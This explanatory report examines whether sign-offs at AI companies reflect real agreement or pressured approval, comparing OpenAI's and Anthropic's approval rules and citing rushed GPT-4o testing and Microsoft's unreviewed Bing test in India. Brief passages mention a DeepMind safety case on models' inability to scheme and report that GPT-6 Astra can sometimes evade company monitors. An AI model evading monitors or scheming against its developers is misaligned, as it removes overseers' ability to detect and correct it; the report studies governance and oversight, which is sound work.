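# Pre-deployment approval at AI companies: telling real agreement from pressured sign-off

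## What an approval gate is and what counts as real agreement

Before an AI company releases a new model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The leading companies each publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and decide whether to release. During this process, the company asks particular people to approve the release. Afterwards it can cite their approval as evidence that people who knew the facts judged the release safe. The weight their approval deserves depends on what they knew, what they thought, and what consequences they would have faced for refusing. A signature alone shows very little of this.

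### From frozen model to launch

In a hypothetical release, a company finishes training a model and freezes it so that nobody changes it during testing. One team measures what the model can do, another works out what harm could follow, and engineers describe the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about explosives. The test results, risk analysis and description of safeguards form the evidence package, which reviewers receive before they sign. Some companies write part of the package as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting.

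*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the next stage as a loop. The company compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or the company halts the release. Each round changes the product a little, so a reviewer who read the package a few days before signing may be approving a different version.

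The approval gate is the point that a model may not pass until named people have approved it. Some of the people involved are advisers, whose recommendations the decision-maker may reject, and others are approvers, who have a veto because the rules require their approval before release. The effect of a refusal distinguishes the two better than job titles do. If the chief executive may go ahead anyway, the person who refused was an adviser, whatever the form called their signature. In the Anthropic policy excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination with feedback from others.

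A reviewer gives assent when they have seen the evidence, judge the release acceptable and could have refused without serious consequences. They may also attach a reservation, which is a recorded doubt or condition ("approved, provided that image uploads stay off until the second round of tests"). Dissent is a recorded judgement that the release should not go ahead as proposed. An override is an authorised decision to release the model despite dissent or a negative recommendation. All of this belongs in the audit trail, the time-stamped record of who saw, wrote, changed and approved what.

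Some models are in use before they reach any such gate. Companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about those decisions. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may have little internal governance of them.

### Four tests of assent

European data protection law relies heavily on consent, so regulators have had to define when consent is valid. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Most of these criteria also apply to a release decision. The signer should be informed, be free to refuse, and approve the exact model version and launch conditions. A further criterion is that the signer has enough time to judge.

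A 1980 merger shows how experienced people can fail several of these at once. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Supreme Court of Delaware, 1985), shareholders sued the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing business, for approving its sale at $55 a share. The buyer had demanded an answer by Sunday evening. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, called a board meeting for Saturday noon without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes and did not mention that he had proposed the $55 price himself. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. They knew the company well, and four of the five outside directors ran companies of their own, but this expertise did not make up for the missing evidence package. The court held that their decision "was not the product of an informed business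 judgment" and found them liable.

The same board also failed the test of exactness when, some weeks later, it approved amendments to the agreement that nobody had yet drafted. Two days afterwards, the buyer's side produced a text that differed considerably from what Van Gorkom had described and made a better offer harder to obtain. The equivalent at an AI company would be approving a model with a filter, then launching it without the filter for some customers.

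It can be hard to tell even which evidence an AI company used for a given decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its public fact sheet, cited that safety case. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. Readers who don't know whether a safety case informed a release can't know what the people who approved the release relied on.

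Time gets its own test because a signer can have every document and still be unable to use them. A complete package that arrives an hour before the deadline informs nobody. (OpenAI's compressed review of GPT-4o in 2024 is the best-known AI example.)

Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition for an employee to meet. Under the European guidelines, employees can consent freely only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has no adverse consequences at all, because they depend on their employer. Hardly any approval inside a company would meet that standard. But the guidelines concern an employee's own personal data, where refusing should have no adverse consequences. An approver's job includes some refusals that will annoy people and lead to bad-tempered meetings. "Without serious cost" is therefore a more sensible standard for approvals, although it doesn't settle which consequences are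 serious or which kinds of influence are fair.

### Where persuasion ends and pressure begins

Philosophers usually start from the difference between a threat and an offer. A threat proposes to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes two that come from the philosopher Robert Nozick. One is what normally happens, and the other is what morality requires. The same proposal can be an offer by one baseline and a threat by the other. At a company where people who block launches routinely lose their next promotion, a manager who says "sign this and your promotion is safe" is making an offer by the first baseline but a threat by the second, because approvers' promotions should never have been at stake.

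On what Kiener calls moralised views of coercion, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so an employer who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" is not coercing anyone. By that standard, a company may insist that an approver read the package, attend the meeting and answer by a reasonable date, since those are the duties of the role. It may not dictate the answer, because an approver who must say yes is no longer doing the job that the gate exists for.

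Courts have drawn a similar line. In the California case *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police had arrested a schoolteacher on charges of homosexual activity, which a court later dismissed. By his account, the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment when he had not slept for forty hours. They told him that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the case unless he resigned at once. He signed the resignation. The appeal court found no duress, because school officials were entitled to start dismissal proceedings, but it found that his account, if true, amounted to undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment".

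The judges listed seven signs that tend to occur together in such cases:

- discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
- signing in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- heavy emphasis on the harm that delay would do
- several persuaders against one person
- no outside adviser for that person
- claims that there is no time to get advice

They also described what a fair request would have looked like. The superintendent could have conveyed much the same message by waiting a day or two, calling the teacher in during business hours, explaining the options, telling him he was free to consult anyone he liked, and asking for an answer the next day.

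Applied to a release, the court's phrase distinguishes persuading a reviewer from pressuring one, which can look alike from outside. An executive who shows a doubtful reviewer a new test result, or agrees to add a safeguard, is giving the reviewer a reason to reconsider. If the reviewer then signs, the signature is assent, however long the argument lasted. An executive who repeats that the launch event is tomorrow and that everyone else has signed has given the reviewer no new reason to think the model is safe.

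Legal duress is too narrow a test of real agreement. To undo an agreement for economic duress, a party must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the signature, and that there was no reasonable alternative. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a travel agent had signed away its claims to unpaid commission after the airline, its main supplier, cut its ticket allocation and gave notice to end their contract. Nobody disputed the last two requirements, but the agent lost because the airline's hard bargaining was lawful and fell short of the reprehensible conduct that earlier cases had required. The agent's signature was therefore binding, but it doesn't show that the agent believed the commission was not owed. Someone reading a release approval wants to know what the signer thought, and lawful pressure can hide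 that.

Sign-off can also be pressured without a threat. Dougherty (2020) observes in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* that people can be afraid of how others will react to a refusal even when nobody has threatened them. Philosophers often reserve the word "coercion" for stronger forms of pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* excludes mere disapproval by stipulation. But the same entry quotes John Stuart Mill's complaint that social intolerance "induces men to disguise" their opinions, and an approval that disguises the approver's opinion is unreliable. Pressured sign-off therefore needs a definition that doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. It is approval by someone who would have refused, delayed or added conditions if not for the deadline or fear of the consequences.

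### Four states behind one signature

A reviewer who passes all four tests may still not think the release is a good idea, because a free and well-informed person can sign for other reasons. The same signature can reflect at least four states of mind.

The signer may agree with the decision, or may disagree but accept it because they think someone else has the right to make it. Such acceptance can be legitimate. Reviewers will sometimes differ on uncertain evidence, and an organisation cannot function if everyone obstructs decisions they would have made differently. Company law has a settled way of handling this. Under the Vermont Statutes' *Quorum and voting* section, a majority vote is normally the act of the whole board, and a director who objects can have the dissent entered in the minutes. A director who votes in favour loses the right to dissent. Acceptance becomes misleading when the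 file records it as a plain yes, because a later reader will count the signer as one more person who judged the model safe. An honest record would show the dissent, the acceptance and who overrode the objection.

In silent acquiescence, the reviewer has doubts, or no settled view, and lets the approval go through without comment. The philosopher John Simmons thinks silence can be consent under certain conditions. In his example, which Edward discusses, a chairman moves the next board meeting to Tuesday at eight, asks "Any objections?" and hears none. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent Individual Will and Political Obligation* gives two of Simmons's conditions. People must know that the situation calls for their consent, and they must have a definite and reasonable period in which to object. A message posted in a busy chat channel at half past four, announcing a launch at five unless anyone objects, would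 probably meet neither condition.

The Vermont rule treats silence more harshly. A director who is present when the board acts counts as having assented unless the director objected to the meeting itself or put a dissent or abstention on record. This is a sensible way to stop directors from disowning a decision once it goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to what a quiet director believed.

Finally, the signer may not have read what they signed. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement on Saturday evening while hosting a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it. The directors later said that they had attached two conditions to their approval, one of them a right to accept any better offer. The minutes did not mention that right. If nobody writes a reservation down, the record looks the same as it would for full agreement.

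### What pressure does to the information in a signature

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to put a figure on the damage. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of the models that reach a company's gate are ready for release. Reviewers sign 98% of the models they judge ready and 10% of those they judge unready. Suppose also that their judgement is always correct. The probability that a signed model is ready is then

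(0.98 × 0.80) / (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.784 / 0.804 ≈ 97.5%.

If pressure raises the share of unready models they sign from 10% to 70% and nothing else changes, the second term in the denominator grows from 0.02 to 0.14. The answer then falls to 0.784 / 0.924, or about 85%.

| Of 1,000 candidate models | Reviewers free to refuse | Reviewers under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ready models signed (of 800) | 784 | 784 |
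| Unready models signed (of 200) | 20 | 140 |
| Unready models stopped | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that a signed model is ready | 97.5% | 84.8% |

Before anyone signed, the chance that the model was ready was 80%. A signature given freely raises that by more than seventeen percentage points, and one given under pressure raises it by about five. If reviewers signed unready models at the same 98% rate as ready ones, a signature would add nothing. The pressured reviewers in the right-hand column can tell which models are unready just as well as those in the left-hand column, but they no longer record what they know on the form.

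Real reviewers make mistakes. If they mistake a fifth of the unready models for ready ones and sign those at the usual 98% rate, a signature raises confidence that a model is ready to about 93% without pressure and about 84% with it. These mistakes make a signature weaker evidence even without pressure, and pressure still removes most of the evidential value that remains.

An outsider usually also can't tell from the record whether a given signature was made under pressure. If half of all reviews take place under pressure, the outsider has to use the average. Reviewers then sign 40% of unready models, and a signed model has about a 91% chance of being ready, assuming again that reviewers never misjudge a model. The outsider has to apply the same 91% whether the reviewer gave in or read everything, had time and could have said no.

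## Who advises, who signs and who decides at AI companies

How much a signature means depends partly on rules the company wrote long before the release. Those rules determine who may refuse, who chooses those people, and whether anyone must record a refusal. At OpenAI, a group of advisers makes recommendations and the chief executive decides, while at Anthropic, the chief executive and a second officer approve a periodic report on the risks of the company's models. Neither company's published rules require a board vote before an ordinary release.

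### OpenAI: a recommendation and one decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to large changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it.

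Two documents make up most of the evidence package. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs closer study, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could happen, which safeguard addresses each route to it, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the information is weak.

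The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or different conditions for release. None of these options is a flat "do not release", though finding the safeguards inadequate comes close. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its requests as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible.

The group only advises, however much weight its opinion carries in practice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. This person may reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group taking part. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by withholding its view.

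There are decent reasons to let one person make the final decision. A committee that can stall a release without answering for the consequences may become careless about the harm delay can cause, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible when a single executive decides. Speed is a weaker reason, because OpenAI's safety advisory group can already fast-track a report when a severe risk develops quickly, and the chief executive's right to proceed without the group is not limited to emergencies.

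The same executive, or a delegate, also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, which OpenAI says is meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. The one-year term also lets the company wait for a troublesome member's term to end instead of dismissing them.

The chair makes any final decisions that the group needs, and so can recommend release even if, say, four of seven members think the safeguards are too weak. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, but it has no rule requiring a record of members' individual views. The chief executive, or an employee who exercises the right to request a summary, might therefore read a favourable recommendation without learning that most of the group disagreed.

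The group has more authority over two preliminary matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Coverage matters because a model outside the framework never reaches this gate.

The board is above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, but the framework doesn't require its approval before launch. (The section on safeguards that hold against a determined chief executive covers how boards have used such powers.) The power to reverse a decision is most useful before the public has the model. Once OpenAI has published a model's weights, for instance, reversing the decision would not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

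### What OpenAI has to write down

OpenAI (2026) added to its record-keeping duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework does not change how decisions are made and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides.

For each covered model it approves, OpenAI must document why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The conditions are more useful to a later reader, who can check them against events, which is hard to do with a statement that the company considered the risk carefully. For example, if the company accepts a risk because a filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents, it should be able to say in advance that the reasoning fails once somebody publishes a reliable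 way round the filter.

The duty also covers smaller harms than the older *Preparedness Framework*, which refers to thousands of deaths. It applies to a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Still, this is a justification for going ahead. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and outside experts' views inform it "as available and appropriate", but it need not include the objections of an adviser who argued against the release. A company could comply fully with a well-argued file that contains only the arguments for release.

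The document also does not identify a person who is accountable for the judgement. It assigns legal responsibility to companies within the group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible under California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the European code, with the Irish company's board overseeing these risks for EU purposes. A regulator can tell from this which company to pursue. To find out who weighed the evidence, a reader has to go back to the older framework, which gives that role to the chief executive or an unnamed delegate.

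### The Astra release

The strictest rules in OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework require the company to halt development of a model that reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in some training, tighter security and a plan to revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewriting had already begun.

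*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An advisory group can only be as well informed as the people who prepare its reports, so reorganising those staff could weaken its recommendations even if the formal rules stay the same.

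OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, makes seven points about the model's hacking ability, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring. None of them mentions what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, who approved the release or whether anyone objected. The overview does include unwelcome findings, among them that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

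OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more employees could use Astra as a coding agent. This partly addresses the complaint that companies use their strongest models internally with little governance.

OpenAI has also adopted a rule for research and internal use that treats doubt differently from its release procedure. When automated monitoring detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under the release procedure, unresolved doubt in the Safety Advisory Group doesn't stop a release unless the chief executive agrees with it. Pausing a training run for an afternoon is much less disruptive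 than postponing a launch, but the monitoring rule shows that OpenAI can make caution the default when it wants to.

More recently, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover dispute resolution and the publication of findings. Such assessors can improve the evidence package, and publication makes an unfavourable finding harder to hide, but assessing a model is different from approving its release.

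### Anthropic: two officers and a periodic report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version since February. Anyone who reads that Anthropic approved something "under the policy" therefore needs to know which version applied that day. According to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026), one of the intermediate versions gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that the company set up to help keep it to its public mission.

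The main approval concerns a Risk Report, which covers all publicly deployed models and some that the company uses only internally. It goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with the internal feedback and any available external feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment.
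4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.

Under the third and fourth steps, an internal critic's written objection has to reach the people who decide, and afterwards the people who supervise them, without depending on a chair to pass it on. OpenAI's rules don't guarantee this. But reviewers are still only giving feedback on a document, and they don't have to record a judgement about whether to release the model. A reviewer can write that the evidence on sabotage is thin without saying whether the company should go ahead anyway. The written comments also don't show whether staff held anything back.

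The policy names both the chief executive and the officer, so presumably each can refuse. But Anthropic provides no rule for what happens if they disagree, and it describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" without saying who designates them. If the chief executive chooses the officer and can replace them, the officer's signature may be less independent than it looks.

Board members and trustees become approvers in one situation. A company may argue that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The extra check makes sense because the argument gets easier to make as other developers become more reckless. But the policy doesn't say who determines whether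 the argument played a "major" role, and the executives who would lose their sole authority are well placed to call it minor.

OpenAI treats the same argument differently. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The same executive still makes the decision.

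The two companies' approvers also answer somewhat different questions. OpenAI's advisers assess whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, while Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. That reasoning may be persuasive, but it changes what an approval means. An approver at Anthropic may sign while believing that a model is dangerous in absolute terms, provided that they think the benefits are greater, so their signature is not proof that they judged the model safe.

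### Approving a report and approving a release

Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. If Anthropic published one in March, released a model in May and published the next report in August, the March approval would fail the test of exactness for the May model. It couldn't show that anyone had accepted the risks of that model, because the March report didn't cover it.

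Anthropic partly covers the gap between Risk Reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model too. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. But the policy's steps for attaching internal feedback and sending it to the board and the Trust apply to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses. For a release between reports, an outsider can therefore be fairly sure that the officer approved it, but much less sure what objections the officer saw.

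The Trust can request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory when a report covers models that can automate AI research to a dangerous degree and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers must address any disagreement with the report's main claims, so this is one place where Anthropic's rules do require an explicit statement of disagreement. Anthropic also asks them to publish their findings. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, so their objections can arrive weeks after the chief executive and the officer have approved. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

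At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. A wide readership makes it harder to misstate the evidence, since some of those readers ran the tests. The policy guarantees these readers the report but not the internal feedback, which goes to the two officers, the board and the Trust. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy through channels discussed later, under protection for signers. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The firm could find out whether someone left the feedback off a report, but its remit doesn't cover whether the executives were right to disregard that feedback.

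### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Most companies' safety frameworks include some arrangement of this kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists accountability among the shared features in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Accountability here means that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out their policies. METR adds that each policy takes its own approach.

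The 2025 versions of four other companies' frameworks mostly left the decision with management. At Google DeepMind, a model that had reached a danger threshold could go on general release only after a corporate governance body judged its safety case adequate. This is a full approval gate, but readers can't tell how independent the body is without knowing who sits on it. Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who would receive the test documentation with a recommendation. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each main area of risk, but that responsibility doesn't by itself include a veto.

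### What the European code adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Meta declined to sign the code that summer, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Before putting such a model on the European market, a signatory must prepare a report for the European Commission's AI Office that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows these two requirements closely. The code also asks for a description of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision. This third requirement is the most promising for judging an approval because an honest description would have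 to mention an override, although a vague one, such as "senior leadership reviewed the evidence", could still be enough to meet it.

The code separates four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and providing assurance that the whole system works. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Signatories must promote a culture in which staff can challenge decisions, and give the people who assess risks enough independence. These requirements make it more likely that someone will object, but they don't give the objector a veto, and a company whose chief executive has the final say can still comply.

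### Scoring the frameworks

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The governance criteria include an internal audit function, outside auditors, a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and a culture in which people speak up. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

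Those scores are low, but they are based on companies' documents. A company loses marks if its framework never mentions its strong board committee, and it can gain them by describing a committee that has never refused anything. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so they are a poor guide to either company's present rules. They are better evidence of how little the industry had committed to in writing by the end of 2025. A culture of speaking up is probably the hardest item to grade this way, because any company can promise one in a sentence.

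OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules are specific enough to compare directly. The table separates Anthropic's ordinary Risk Reports from the two situations in which its procedure changes.

| Decision | Who can block it | Who appoints them | Is dissent recorded? | Who sees the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of a covered model | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The board appoints the chief executive, who appoints the advisers or delegates the task | The group's decision and reasoning, with no rule on individual members' views | The chief executive; the board committee, which can demand reports; employees who request a summary; the public, through published reasons for the release |
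| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive; the policy doesn't state who designates the officer | Internal feedback goes with the report, but nobody has to record a vote | The board and the Trust see the report and feedback; at least 200 employees see the full report; the public sees a redacted one |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The same two officers, the board and the Trust | The policy doesn't cover appointments to the board or the Trust | As for an ordinary report | As for an ordinary report |
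| Anthropic: release between Risk Reports | The Responsible Scaling Officer | As for an ordinary report | No specific rule | The public sees a system card, and a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones |

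## AI launches where safety review was rushed, skipped or overruled

Outsiders know how approval gates work under pressure mainly because a few launches troubled someone enough to talk about them. In some, reviewers had too little time. In one, a model reached the public before the responsible board had looked at it. In others, an executive reportedly misstated what reviewers had cleared, or managers went ahead despite an objection.

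The evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission he had funded. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes how the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of sworn depositions, before the trial in spring 2026. Witnesses had a reason to be careful, because lying under oath is a crime, but several were repeating what colleagues had told them and had no first-hand knowledge of it. Documents written at the time are often better evidence. Anonymous accounts in newspapers are harder to judge, although a company's reply sometimes confirms the main facts.

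### Too little time: GPT-4o and the 2025 models

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply the *Preparedness Framework* it had adopted the year before. OpenAI said that month that it would not release a model scoring above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down. The new Safety Advisory Group would review a scorecard of the risks.

OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Three people described the pressure to the Post, anonymously because they feared retaliation, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024) later reported, also from unnamed sources, that staff had nine days,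 which may be the same period counted differently.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, who also asked for anonymity, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem. In April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

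The fallback plan is a useful defence against pressured sign-off. A reviewer who finds a problem just before a launch normally has to choose between signing and spoiling the event. A tested substitute makes it much easier to refuse the new version, because the event can still go ahead. But this works only if somebody recognises the problem in time. The team producing the evidence was short of time, and it had warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would also have limited time to analyse the results.

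It is less clear whether anyone was pressured into signing off. Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the people quoted said they would have refused it. The representative did say his team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again", which suggests they would have taken longer if they could. The article doesn't identify who gave the final approval. OpenAI published the model's system card in August, about three months after the launch, so the public saw the test results too late to influence the decision.

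OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future. But in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that the company was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

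OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the change, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers had in mind, and the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that people noticed after weeks of experimenting. A shorter schedule is therefore most worrying for a model with new kinds of abilities that nobody has written tests for yet.

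### No review beforehand: Bing in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or before anyone built it into another product. A public test of a search engine running on a new model would seem to fall under this rule.

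In late 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, he says colleagues told him Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and by his account it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

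Kokotajlo spoke on the record but was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft disputed his account. Its spokesperson said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 technology Microsoft released, in early 2023. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), later wrote in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had reversed its position and admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval.

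In 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous. But according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she argued that companies need to get into the habit of following their safety procedures before the technology becomes more powerful. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the directors about the India test was one of the incidents behind his brief dismissal in 2023.

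This evidence doesn't establish who decided to start the test or what pressure they were under, but the commercial background is better documented. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a September 2022 memo in which Murati complained of "constant panic" and wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing excerpted by Heath that Microsoft had made revenue of that size a condition of its next $10 billion. The filing is one side's argument, and the matching figures don't prove that money caused anyone to skip the review, but they help explain why people at both companies would have been impatient.

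Microsoft missed this review, which is surprising because it helped run the process. The board could review a model only if somebody submitted it, and Microsoft apparently had a working copy that it could release to users without the board's permission. An approver in that position has a formal veto but no practical way to use it. A technical block on public release until the board approved the model would have stopped a forgetful or impatient product team from going ahead.

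Before the main Bing launch in February 2023, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot based on OpenAI's unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched anyway, and the early product gave inaccurate and biased answers. Microsoft says the predecessor of the joint safety board had approved the technology. Both accounts can be true if the people who gave the warning were not the people who approved it, or if the approval came with reservations that Microsoft later left out. In either case, someone who saw only the approval would not have known about OpenAI's warning.

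### Clearances that were misreported

When a company skips a review, anyone who asks for the approval will find that there isn't one, but colleagues may have no reason to ask if an executive wrongly says that reviewers have cleared the model.

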